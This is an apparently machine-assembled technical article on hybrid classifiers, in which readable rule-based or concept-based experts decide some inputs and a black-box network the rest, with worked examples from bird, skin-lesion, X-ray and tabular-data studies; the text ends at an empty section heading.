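# Hybrid label predictors: interpretable experts for some inputs, a black box for the rest

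## What is a hybrid label predictor, and what problem does it answer?

A hybrid label predictor is a classifier that combines two kinds of model. Small models that a person can read, such as a short list of rules, decide the inputs they can handle, and an opaque model, usually a deep neural network, decides the rest. The opaque model is called a black box because people cannot follow how it reaches an answer. Researchers hope to get exact reasons for a large share of the decisions while keeping most of the black box's accuracy. They have built such systems for photographs of birds and skin lesions, chest X-rays, and tables of records such as patients' test results.

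### The concept bottleneck and where it fails

The image versions start from the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a classifier into two stages. The concept predictor g takes the image x and outputs a value for each concept on a fixed list. A concept is a property that a person can name and check, such as the colour of a wing. The label predictor f takes only those values and outputs the class, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

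Their bird experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. The concept predictor was a large, opaque image network. The label predictor was a single linear layer with one weight per attribute for each species, so a person can see which attributes count towards which bird. A user can also correct a wrong attribute by hand and see how the prediction changes.

*CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than its name, to attribute-based methods from 2009. Those methods needed people to annotate the concepts in every training image. Many recent versions avoid that work by taking concepts from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

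The label predictor can receive concept values in two forms, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Hard concepts are yes-or-no values, while soft concepts are predicted probabilities, such as 0.7 for "black wing". Soft concepts keep more information, but they can also carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names describe, a problem that researchers call leakage.

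A concept bottleneck can reduce accuracy. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, a standard network misclassified 17.5% of test images. The bottleneck model's error was 19.9% when they trained both stages jointly, which let the concepts adapt slightly to the task, and about 24% when they trained the concept predictor on concepts alone. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network. Still, *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists lower accuracy than the underlying black box as a known challenge, and attributes this to the difficulty of learning rare concepts.

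A single readable label predictor can go wrong when members of a class look different, as bay-breasted warblers do. A male in spring has a chestnut crown and flanks, while an autumn bird is mostly olive-green. A rule requiring chestnut flanks will miss many autumn birds, but loosening it to include them will also admit other greenish warblers. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, compared explanations for this species. Models with one readable label predictor gave the same generic set of concepts for every photograph of it. The several small models in their own system, "route, interpret, repeat", gave different concepts, with grey legs in the rules of one, a solid belly pattern in those of another and a multicoloured back in those of a third. They found the same pattern with malignant skin lesions. A single model cited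 an atypical pigment network and a blue-whitish veil for every case, while one of the specialised models combined the veil with regression structures (signs that part of the lesion has faded) and another used irregular streaks and dots.

The bird data make this worse. The crowdworkers' attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half the crows have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. They acknowledge exceptions where something hides part of the bird, or where sex or age changes its appearance. If the concept predictor outputs what the photograph of such a bird shows, its output may not satisfy the species rule, but if it outputs the species profile, the concept is false of the photograph.

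Even a well-fitting rule fails when its inputs are wrong. When Koh and colleagues trained the concept predictor separately on the birds, it got about 3.4% of concept values wrong on average, or nearly four of the 112 attributes per photograph. In Park's experiments on the same birds, hard and soft models both got about 95% of concept values right but only about 67% of species. A label predictor trained on true concepts suffers in particular because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out, it isn't given noisy predicted concepts until it is in use. The knee X-rays give direct evidence that mispredicted concepts do damage. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts with their true values, the typical error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

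Sometimes the list lacks a concept that the label predictor needs. The knee dataset includes most of its clinical concepts only for people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee. The concepts therefore could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, and Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. No label predictor, interpretable or not, can recover a distinction that is missing from its inputs, but a network that takes the X-ray itself as input is not limited to the recorded concepts.

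### The hybrid as a function

The hybrid keeps the concept predictor and changes what comes after it. It needs three parts. An interpretable expert e is a readable model that decides only a subset of inputs. The residual r is the opaque model that decides the inputs no expert takes. The selector s, which some papers call a gate or a router, outputs 1 to accept an input for the expert and 0 to pass it on. For any input x the hybrid H gives:

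H(x) = e(x) if s(x) = 1

H(x) = r(x) if s(x) = 0

Passing an input to the residual is called deferral. In some other systems, the input goes to a person instead. When there are several experts, each has its own selector. The selectors are applied in order, and the input goes to the residual only if none of them selects it. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define the same function using a simple model, a complex model and a region of the input space where the simple model applies.

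Tabular data needs no concept predictor, since columns such as age are already readable. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) gives an example learned from heart-disease records. If the patient is under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, the model outputs "heart disease", and a second rule about cholesterol, a thallium test and the number of affected vessels leads to the same output. Otherwise, if the patient is over 40 and the chest pain is not of type 4, it outputs "no heart disease". Patients who match no rule are deferred to the black box, so the rules' conditions also serve as the selector. In the system of Ghosh and colleagues, the selector is instead a small neural network that takes the concept values as input. A mispredicted concept can therefore send a photograph to the wrong model, as well as cause an error in the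 rule applied there.

The residual makes up for missing concepts because it works from the image rather than the list of concepts. Having several experts addresses the warbler problem. Koh and colleagues had already suggested a cruder remedy for incomplete concepts, a side channel from the image to the label that contributes to every prediction. They noted that with this channel, a user who corrects a concept can no longer be sure of changing the prediction cleanly, because the channel may carry the same concept. A hybrid with a selector uses the opaque part only for the deferred inputs.

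### What coverage does to accuracy

Two quantities describe how the expert performs, and both come from work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, define them as follows. Coverage, φ, is the expected value of s(x), which is the share of inputs that the selector accepts. Papers on rule-based hybrids call the same quantity transparency. Selective risk is the average loss on the covered inputs only:

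selective risk = E[ loss(e(x), y) × s(x) ] / φ

where y is the true label and E is the average over the data. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, selective risk is one minus the expert's accuracy on the inputs it takes.

A good selector makes that risk fall quickly as coverage shrinks. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested theirs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The error was 6.79% when the network had to answer everything, 2.43% when it answered 90% of the images and 0.32% when it answered 70%. But their network outputs "don't know" for the remainder, and nobody counts those images as errors. In a hybrid, the residual has to answer them, and its mistakes count. Every input goes to exactly one side, so the total is a weighted average:

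overall accuracy = coverage × expert accuracy + (1 − coverage) × residual accuracy

Each accuracy in this identity is measured only on the inputs its model receives. The residual's figure is easily mistaken for its accuracy on the whole test set. Ghosh and colleagues plot the two products separately and call each one a "proportional accuracy".

A hypothetical example shows how the identity behaves. Of 1,000 photographs, 500 are easy, 300 are medium and 200 are hard. The black box labels 480 of the easy ones, 270 of the medium ones and 150 of the hard ones correctly, or 900 in total. An interpretable expert would label 490, 250 and 100 correctly. The selector first sends the expert only the easy photographs, then adds the medium ones, and finally sends all of them.

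| Coverage | Expert accuracy | Residual accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none covered | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% | 84% | 91% |
| 80% | 92.5% | 75% | 89% |
| 100% | 84% | none left | 84% |

At 50% coverage, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.91, one point better than the black box alone. At 80% it is 0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.89, one point worse. The residual is the same model throughout, but its accuracy falls down the table because it receives a harder mix of photographs. Whether overall accuracy rises or falls depends on which model is more accurate on the photographs that move from the black box to the expert. The expert is more accurate than the black box on the easy group (98% against 96%) and less accurate on the middling group (83% against 90%).

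The gain in both readability and accuracy at the first step in that table does not depend only on convenient numbers. Wang observes that a weak model and a strong one can together outperform the strong one if each example goes to the model that gets it right. Ferry and colleagues offer theoretical support by deriving an upper bound on the probability that a trained hybrid's error exceeds a given level. In a worked example with small decision trees, the bound is tightest at an intermediate coverage, which they call the "sweet spot". The sweet spot moves to lower coverage with a more complex black box, which needs more of the data to avoid overfitting, and to higher coverage with a larger training set. They warn that the bound is loose and should not be used to choose practical values. The argument makes a sweet spot plausible, but whether a given dataset has one must be tested by experiment.

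### Where the idea came from

The earliest precursor of the hybrid label predictor is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 and described an optimal rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection. If the most likely class has probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when p is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether p is above the threshold, not on its exact value, so a method can learn when to reject without estimating probabilities.

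Chow's rule deals with ambiguous inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes these from novel inputs, which resemble little in the training data. The difference matters for hybrids because a residual trained on the same data as the expert may predict no better than the expert on novel inputs.

The idea of dividing the work comes from mixtures of experts. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presented a procedure in which separate networks each learn a subset of the training cases. The procedure split a vowel-recognition task into parts that very simple networks could solve. These experts were simple, but they were designed to learn the task well, not to explain their answers.

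In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the reject option its current name, selective classification, and made the trade-off between risk and coverage the main object of study. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) added a selector to an already trained network to meet a chosen level of risk. *SelectiveNet* then trained the predictor and selector together. Geifman and El-Yaniv justify joint training by comparing it to an exam in which students must answer any five of ten questions. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics should beat one who studies all ten. Ghosh and colleagues train their selectors with SelectiveNet's optimisation method.

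Wang took the step from declining to delegating. The usual way to get reasons out of a black box is to fit an explainer to it afterwards, and Wang's objection is that an explainer only approximates the decision, so that two explainers can give different reasons for the same output. A "partial substitute" avoids this by making the decision itself, on the part of the data where the black box is overkill. Wang's training procedure minimises

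error + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × coverage

and the weight θ₂ works as a price. Leaving the number of rules aside, θ₂ = 0.05 means accepting up to five extra errors for every hundred inputs that move to the rules. In the invented example, the step from 50% to 80% coverage costs 20 extra errors on 300 photographs, or nearly seven per hundred, so the procedure would stop at 50%. At θ₂ = 0.1 it would go on to 80%. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, plot accuracy against coverage for many such settings, with the pure black box at one end of the curve and the pure interpretable model at the other.

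This means that how much of the data a hybrid explains is partly the developer's choice. A developer can get any coverage by accepting some loss of accuracy, so a coverage figure means little unless that loss is reported with it. The value of the explanations also depends on which inputs get them. Wang compares the hybrid to a hospital where a nurse or a resident handles the patients with textbook symptoms and senior doctors see the irregular ones. If hybrids divide their inputs this way, they give readable reasons for the cases where a doctor would need them least. In the image versions, those reasons also rely on concept values estimated by an opaque network.

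## How does "route, interpret, repeat" split a network into experts and a residual?

*Route, Interpret, Repeat* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the paper with the warbler experiment, starts from a working image classifier and moves its decisions to small readable models in rounds. Each round trains a selector and an expert together, then trains a new opaque network for the images the expert doesn't handle. The next round uses this network as its black box. The opaque network from the last round stays in the system as the residual.

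### Concepts from a frozen network

A trained image network has two parts. A long stack of layers turns the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The last few layers turn the embedding into one raw score per class, known as a logit. If z(x) is the embedding of image x and h₀ stands for the last layers, the original black box is

f₀(x) = h₀(z(x))

Ghosh and colleagues first freeze the embedding z, which the concept predictor and all the later opaque networks use as input. Freezing saves computation because each round retrains only a few layers. However, if the embedding has lost the difference between a grey leg and a brown one, no later round can recover it.

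The concept predictor then takes the embedding and outputs a score for each concept. For the bird photographs, they trained it on 108 attributes, which they had cleaned up from the dataset's 312 noisy ones with the method of Koh and colleagues. A second dataset, of 37,322 animal photographs in 50 classes, came with 85 attributes. They then kept only the concepts that the predictor identified with an accuracy or an AUROC above 70% on validation images. AUROC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is the weaker filter, because if only one bird in ten has an attribute, a predictor that always answers "no" is 90% accurate.

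Some datasets have no concept labels. For skin lesions, Ghosh and colleagues took nine concepts from a different collection of lesion images that does have labels, and represented each concept as a direction in the embedding space. To find that direction, they fitted a flat boundary between the embeddings of images with the concept and those without it, then took the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A new image's score for the concept is how far its embedding lies along that direction. This method still requires concept labels, but not for the images that the hybrid will classify.

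For chest X-rays, the concepts can also come from the reports radiologists have already written. A follow-up paper, *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich, 2023), used 107 concepts that software had extracted from these reports. The software also extracts the diagnosis itself, and an expert that received "pneumonia" as an input could simply repeat it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore ask users, in the instructions for their code, to delete "pneumonia" from the concept list by hand before training a pneumonia classifier.

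### The expert and what it copies

Each expert is a small neural network of a type introduced by *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021). It has a separate first layer, or "head", for each class. The head gives every concept an attention weight, and the weights for each class add up to one. The network scales the concept scores by these weights and passes the results through a few hidden units (ten, in the bird experiments) to get the score for that class. The expert is therefore a network, and its rules come from a later step.

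Training keeps the expert readable by penalising the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Four concepts with weights of 0.25 each have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. The penalty therefore favours experts that use few concepts for each class.

The rest of the expert's loss comes from knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to copy a large one. For one image it is

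ℓ = a × T² × KL + (1 − a) × CE + λₑ × (sum of the entropies)

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the expert's class probabilities are from the black box's. CE (cross-entropy) is large when the expert gives the true class a low probability. The number a sets the relative weight of KL and CE, and λₑ, which is 0.0001 in all the experiments, sets the strength of the entropy penalty.

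T is a "temperature" that divides all the logits before they become probabilities. Suppose the black box gives a photograph a logit of 6 for bay-breasted warbler, 4 for another warbler and 0 for a gull. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At T = 10, the setting for the birds, they are 42%, 35% and 23%. The higher temperature makes it much easier for the expert to learn that the black box gives the second warbler a higher logit than the gull. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures.

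For the bird and animal photographs, Ghosh and colleagues set a to 0.9 when the black box was a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, and to 0.99 when it was a vision transformer, a newer design. For the chest X-rays, they used a convolutional network and set a to 0.99. Because these values are so high, the expert mostly learns to reproduce the black box's answers, including the wrong ones, and the true labels have little direct influence. In use, though, the expert's own output is the prediction for the images it takes, as with Wang's partial substitute.

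### Routing in training

The selector turns the concept scores into a number s between 0 and 1. In use, a value of at least 0.5 sends the image to the expert. Training needs something that can change smoothly, so there the number acts as a probability. An image counts towards expert k only as far as all the earlier selectors refused it and this one accepts it:

wₖ = sₖ × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ₋₁)

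Suppose the first selector outputs 0.3 for a photograph and the second outputs 0.7. The photograph has a weight of 0.3 in training expert 1 and (1 − 0.3) × 0.7 = 0.49 in training expert 2. The remaining 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 passes to the opaque network. After training, only one model handles each photograph. Expert 2 decides this one because 0.3 is below the cut-off and 0.7 is above it.

The procedure is greedy because round k does not change the earlier selectors and experts. A photograph routed to the first expert stays there even if the fourth would have explained it better.

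Coverage and selective risk for the round are

φₖ = average of sₖ over all m training images

riskₖ = (average of wₖ × ℓ) / φₖ

The division by φₖ stops the selector from reducing its loss just by accepting less of everything. How it learns which images to accept can be seen from the slope of the risk. In the first round, where w₁ is simply s₁, raising the selector's output slightly for one image x changes the risk at the rate

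(ℓ(x) − risk₁) / (m × φ₁)

The sign depends on whether the expert's loss on that image is below or above the current average. Training raises the selector's output for images that the expert handles better than average and lowers it for the others. Each time the selector drops an image with above-average loss, the average falls, so the remaining images need a lower loss to stay below it. Unless something counteracts this, the selector would keep dropping images until the expert had only the easiest ones.

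The counterweight is a coverage target τ, which the developer sets for each round. Ghosh and colleagues enforce it with the method that Geifman and El-Yaniv devised for SelectiveNet, by adding a squared penalty for falling short:

selective loss = riskₖ + λ × max(0, τₖ − φₖ)²

For the birds, the target was 0.20 and λ was 32. A selector that reaches only 0.15 incurs a penalty of 32 × 0.05² = 0.08. At 0.19 the penalty is 0.0032, and above 0.20 it is zero. The target is a soft minimum, so a selector may end up slightly below it if the extra images would raise the risk by more than the penalty. A larger λ makes the target firmer. For the first expert on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), λ was 1,024, and the same shortfall of 0.05 would incur a penalty of 2.56.

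One more term completes the loss. The auxiliary loss is the plain average of ℓ over all training images, with no selector involved, and it makes up half of the total:

total loss = 0.5 × selective loss + 0.5 × auxiliary loss

Without the auxiliary loss, the selector and expert can reinforce a bad early choice. The expert starts untrained, so any images with a low loss have it by chance. The selector accepts those images, and the expert then trains mostly on them and improves on them, which makes the selector keep choosing them. Geifman and El-Yaniv found the auxiliary loss essential for this reason. They argue that without it, a network focuses on the target fraction before it has learned accurate low-level features, and so overfits to the wrong subset. SelectiveNet computes this loss on a third output, alongside those for prediction and selection. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation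 Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes that output as used only during training.

The argument only partly applies to "route, interpret, repeat". The embedding is frozen, so there are no low-level image features left to learn, and the danger is limited to the expert's own small layers. It is also unclear what the auxiliary loss trains. Ghosh and colleagues describe "an auxiliary interpretable model", but their equation applies the loss to the expert itself. If the equation is right, half of every expert's training goes towards classifying all the images, most of which it will never receive.

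### Shares of what?

The experts' targets cannot be non-overlapping shares of one dataset, because they add up to more than 1. The six bird experts have a target of 0.20 each, for a total of 1.2. The targets for the animal photographs, with a convolutional black box, are 0.4, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.25, which total 1.35. The targets for the skin lesions total 1.4 in one version of the paper and 1.2 in another.

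The formula averages sₖ over all the training images, including those that earlier experts have already taken. Read literally, this makes each target a share of the whole training set, and the shares may overlap. The targets might instead be shares of the images still left, though that doesn't match the formula. In that case, six experts that each took exactly a fifth of the remainder would cover 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74% of the images. That is less than the method requires before it stops, but the targets are minimums, so the experts could have taken more.

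That has a strange consequence. From the second round on, the slope of the risk for image x becomes

(u(x) × ℓ(x) − riskₖ) / (m × φₖ)

where u(x) is the product of the earlier refusals. For an image that expert 1 has certainly taken, u is zero and the slope is as negative as it can get. The formula pushes the second selector hardest towards images that are no longer available.

Suppose the first selector outputs 1 for 20 of 100 photographs and 0 for the rest. If the second selector copies the first, its coverage is 0.20, which meets its target. The first expert already has all 20 photographs, so every weight w₂ is zero. The selective risk is therefore also zero, a perfect score, even though expert 2 has explained nothing new.

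The systems that Ghosh and colleagues trained did not collapse like this. The experts' combined coverage grew from round to round. Either training never reaches the degenerate solution, or the code computes coverage differently from the formula. The instructions published with the X-ray code don't settle which. Users enter one coverage value per round, such as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for edema (fluid in the lungs), but the instructions don't define the total that these values are fractions of.

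Anyone who reimplements the method should count how many new images each expert takes, partly because the coverage in the loss and the coverage in use are different quantities. If six selectors each output 0.4 for every photograph, each exceeds a target of 0.20, and in training the six experts together receive 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%, of the weight. In use, however, no selector reaches 0.5, so the residual decides every photograph. Real selectors are unlikely to be so uniform, since the slope of the risk pushes their outputs towards 0 or 1.

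The X-ray follow-up changed the targets for another reason. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that when a disease appears in few images, the early experts tend to take all of those images at once, without separating different subgroups of patients. They therefore set a target for each class by multiplying the overall target by the class's share of the data. Pneumonia appears in about 750 of the 24,000 test images, or 3%. If the proportion is the same in training, an overall target of 0.4 becomes roughly 0.39 for images without pneumonia and 0.0125 for those with it. As written, the formula requires the selector to accept only one in eighty of the diseased images, so the rest can go to later experts. But these targets are also minimums, and the loss doesn't prevent the first expert from taking all the diseased images.

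### The residual: correction or classifier?

Once expert k has finished training, the method works out what it failed to capture by subtracting its output from that of the network it copied:

rₖ(x) = fₖ₋₁(x) − eₖ(x)

Ghosh and colleagues specify in the follow-up that this is a difference of logits. They then train new last layers hₖ on the frozen embedding, so that the new network fₖ(x) = hₖ(z(x)) matches this difference. The loss for each image is

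ℓ(rₖ, fₖ) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The product is the probability that no expert so far has taken the image, which was 0.21 for the photograph in the earlier example. Images that an expert has clearly taken get little weight, so fₖ specialises in the rest. fₖ then becomes the black box for the next round, and expert k + 1 learns to copy it.

The subtraction is hard to reconcile with how the system uses the result. Suppose the black box gives a photograph logits of 5 for warbler and 3 for sparrow, while the expert gives it 4.5 and 1. Both models choose the warbler, but the differences are 0.5 and 2, so a network that learned them perfectly would choose the sparrow. These differences make sense only as a correction added back to the expert's logits. Yet in Ghosh and colleagues' diagram of the finished system, an image that the selector does not send to an expert goes through fₖ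 alone, and nothing is added back. They also state in the published version that the residuals are not designed to fix the experts' mistakes.

The reported results suggest much more strongly that the residual is a classifier than that it is a correction. On the bird photographs that reached the final residual of the transformer-based system, the residual identified the species correctly 81% of the time, compared with 83% for the original black box on the same photographs. A network that had learned only leftover differences would be unlikely to come that close with 200 species to choose from.

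It is less clear how the training produces such a classifier. The residual's loss may include the true labels, which would explain it. Ghosh and colleagues use the symbol ℓ in both the residual's loss and the expert's, but they define it only for the expert, where it includes a term for the true label. With that term, the residual's loss would train fₖ to predict the class, whatever the difference of logits was. In their instructions for the X-ray code, the residual has a separate training step that loads all the experts so far, which confirms only the order of the algorithm.

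The sensible reading is that the final residual is a classifier in its own right, the r in the definition of the hybrid. This also matters for the experts, which copy fₖ₋₁ from the second round on. If that network held differences, the later experts' rules would explain a gap between two models, and a user would mistake them for reasons why a bird is a warbler.

### When the rounds stop

In the published version, the rounds end when the experts together cover at least 90% of the images or when the residual's accuracy falls below 70%. The early version by Ghosh and colleagues set the coverage threshold at 85%. For the X-ray follow-up, they give only the 90% rule.

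The second condition exists because the next expert learns to imitate each residual. The remaining images get harder every round, and the network trained on them gets less accurate. An expert distilled from a network that is often wrong would give simple rules for bad predictions. The 70% threshold is rough, though, because 70% accuracy is a better result when choosing among 200 bird species than on a yes-or-no diagnosis, where a coin toss gets 50%.

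The bird systems needed six experts, the first chest X-ray systems needed three, and the follow-up used four or five per disease. The coverage rule presumably ended the process for the birds, since both final residuals were still above 80% accuracy. The pseudocode takes the number of rounds and all the targets as inputs, so a developer has to choose them beforehand and rerun the procedure if it stops too early. Ghosh and colleagues report that the experts and residuals took less computation to train than the black box did, because the experts are shallow and each residual updates only its last layers, so rerunning the procedure is practical.

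### Reading a rule off an expert

The last step extracts rules, one image at a time. The expert first classifies the image using all the concepts. The procedure then ranks the concepts by attention weight and keeps only those above a high cut-off. If the expert no longer gives its original answer, the procedure lowers the cut-off to add one concept at a time until it does. The concepts it has kept go into the rule.

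Suppose an expert calls a photograph a bay-breasted warbler, and its three most-attended concepts are a striped back, grey legs and a plain wing. With the striped back alone, the expert predicts another species. When grey legs are added, it predicts bay-breasted warbler again, and the search ends. The rule for this photograph is "striped back AND grey legs → bay-breasted warbler", which leaves out the wing.

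A concept that is absent from the image appears in the rule with a NOT. One of Ghosh and colleagues' skin-lesion experts classified some lesions as benign because they had no blue-whitish veil, and others because they had neither the veil nor an atypical pigment network. For the animal images, one expert recognised beavers by the single concept "water", while another used "grey", "nocturnal" and "old world".

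"Route, interpret, repeat" describes a whole class by joining the rules for its individual images with OR. The result is in disjunctive normal form, a set of alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. According to *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), a logic network's formula should be true exactly when the network's output for the class is "yes". The search in "route, interpret, repeat" checks only that the kept concepts are enough to restore the answer for one photograph. It never tests the rule on another photograph that satisfies it.

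Nothing limits a rule's length either. If the expert spreads its attention over many concepts, the cut-off has to drop far enough to admit many of them before the expert's original answer returns. For the rhinoceros auklet, a seabird, one expert distilled from the transformer needed six concepts on average. The corresponding expert from the convolutional network needed about 80, and another from that network used 105 of the 108 concepts available. Each condition in such a long rule is readable, but few people could check them all against a photograph.

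Even a short rule explains only what the expert did with the photograph. The selector determined which expert, if any, would receive it, and the method extracts no rule for the selector, which is a neural network.

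## How can the rule for deferring itself be made readable?

Other hybrids avoid an opaque selector by using a single readable model both to predict and to defer. This model can be a set of rules, a weighted sum or a decision tree, and "defer" is one of its outputs, alongside the class labels. A person can then trace a deferral in the same way as a prediction. Most of these methods are for tabular data with two classes, although the newest also work on concepts predicted from images.

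### Rule sets, weighted sums and companion lists

A hybrid rule set, which Wang introduced in 2019, defers an input to the black box when none of its rules match. It checks the rules for the positive class first, so an input that matches both a positive and a negative rule gets the positive label. Training needs only the black box's predictions on the training data, so the black box's owner can keep its technical details secret, which Wang and Lin see as a practical advantage.

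Ferry and colleagues put the training objective in a general form:

objective = error + λ × complexity + β × share of inputs deferred

The error covers the whole hybrid, including the black box's mistakes on deferred inputs. β sets the penalty for deferring. Wang's version instead subtracts a reward for coverage, which changes the objective only by a constant because the covered and deferred shares add up to one. Wang's first paper measures complexity by the number of rules, while Wang and Lin's uses the total number of conditions. Wang and Lin warn that without a complexity term, training would overfit by picking long rules that are very accurate on a handful of cases.

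Wang and Lin's other hybrid replaces the rules with a weighted sum of features and two cut-offs. Suppose a patient gets points for age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the cut-offs are 3 and 7. A score above 7 means "heart disease", a score below 3 means "no heart disease", and a patient who scores 5 goes to the black box. Moving the cut-offs further apart lowers coverage. This hybrid defers only when the score is between the cut-offs, whereas the inputs that a rule set defers on can be anywhere in the data.

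Both designs give one hybrid for each setting of the weights in the training objective, so a user who wants a different coverage has to train again. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, avoid this by putting the rules in a fixed order and letting the user hand over to the black box after any of them. If the first rule covers 30% of cases, the next adds 20% and the last adds 25%, the list gives hybrids with 30%, 50% and 75% coverage. The training objective is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, minus a penalty for long lists. A good early rule raises this objective a lot because every longer version of the hybrid contains it. Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people how much accuracy they would give up for a readable decision. The answers varied so much that they recommend letting the end user choose the coverage.

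### Why random search gives unstable coverage

With 300 candidate rules there are 2³⁰⁰ possible rule sets, far too many to try one by one. Wang first discards rules that match too few cases to repay their complexity penalty, then searches at random. The search starts with no rules, and each step adds or removes one, aiming to improve accuracy, simplicity or coverage with about equal probability. It sometimes accepts a change that makes the objective worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. The probability of accepting an increase of Δ is

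exp(−Δ / temperature)

and the temperature falls as the search goes on. In Wang's formula, however, the temperature falls only to 1, while adding a single rule may change the objective by just a few hundredths. At Δ = 0.02, the search would still accept 98% of harmful changes in its last steps. The software may use a different schedule, but a search that follows the printed formula keeps wandering, and its result depends on the best rule set it happens to pass.

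Ferry and colleagues measured how β affects coverage by training hybrid rule sets with 20 values of β, spread over four orders of magnitude, and repeating each run with different random seeds. They used criminal records to predict whether a person would reoffend, and census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Coverage varied widely between runs with the same settings, so raising β didn't reliably raise coverage. On the census data, coverage also jumped from zero to about 50% when β was near 0.01.

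Companion lists had a similar problem, since their rules also come from a random local search. Ferry and colleagues trained them with ten random seeds. In half of the runs on the criminal records, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75%, because the lists had no coverage level in between. On the census data, a user who wanted 25% would have had to accept 50%, also in half of the runs.

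### Coverage as a hard constraint

Ferry and colleagues developed HybridCORELS in response, replacing both the coverage weight and the random search. The user sets a minimum coverage, such as 60%, and the algorithm looks for the best rule list that reaches it. It builds on CORELS, an earlier algorithm that uses branch and bound to find a provably optimal rule list.

Branch and bound starts from the empty list and extends it by one rule at a time. For each partial list it calculates the lowest objective that any extension could reach:

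lower bound = (errors so far + unavoidable errors) / N + λ × (rules so far + 1)

N is the number of training records. Unavoidable errors come from records with identical features but different labels, since any model must get some of those wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 records, λ is 0.01, and the best complete list so far has an objective of 0.20. A partial list of two rules makes 150 errors, and 30 errors are unavoidable among the records it doesn't cover. Its lower bound is 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21. No extension can beat 0.20, so the algorithm discards the partial list and every list that begins with it.

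To enforce the coverage requirement, the algorithm explores lists as before but accepts one as the best so far only if it covers enough of the training data. The lower bounds remain valid, so the final list is still optimal among those that meet the requirement. Ferry and colleagues keep a tiny β to break ties in favour of higher coverage.

The algorithm's choice is "optimal" only within a fixed pool of up to 300 rules, so a better rule may exist outside it. Each rule in the pool has one or two conditions or is the negation of such a rule. Proving optimality also requires the search to finish, and Ferry and colleagues limited each run to an hour and 8 GB of memory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes the result as a certificate for the interpretable component, so it doesn't cover how well the black box was trained. The minimum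 coverage is guaranteed only on the training data, although coverage on new data was very close to it.

### Should the black box come first?

Pan and colleagues, Wang, and Wang and Lin all start with a trained black box and then fit the readable model around it, an order that Ferry and colleagues call "Post-Black-Box". Its advantage is that the rules can correct the black box. When the rules are fitted, it is already known exactly which training records the black box gets wrong, so a rule that handles some of those records correctly lowers the total error.

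HybridCORELS can also work in the opposite order, "Pre-Black-Box", which Ferry and colleagues introduced. It learns the rules first and then trains a black box that specialises in the remaining records. The black box's errors can't be counted while the rules are being learned, so the objective includes only its unavoidable ones. An extra rule can then never reduce the error, but it always adds to the complexity penalty. Without a hard constraint on minimum coverage, the best list would therefore contain no rules.

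The black box could then train on the deferred records alone, but at high coverage there may be too few of them. Ferry and colleagues instead keep all the training records and give the deferred ones more weight:

weight of record i = e^α / W if the rules defer it, and 1 / W if they cover it

W is the sum of the numerators, so the weights add up to one. At α = 0, the black box trains on all records equally. At α = 2, a deferred record counts about 7.4 (e²) times as much as a covered one. If the rules defer 200 of 1,000 records, those records have 20% of the total weight at α = 0 and 65% at α = 2.

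Values of 1 or 2 improved the black box's accuracy on deferred test records most often. Stronger specialisation sometimes led to overfitting when the rules covered 95% of the data. The weights cannot correct a bad division of records between the rules and the black box, though, because the rules are fixed before the black box trains. "Route, interpret, repeat" combines the two training orders, since each expert copies an existing network and a new network then trains on the remaining images.

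### What the guarantees cover

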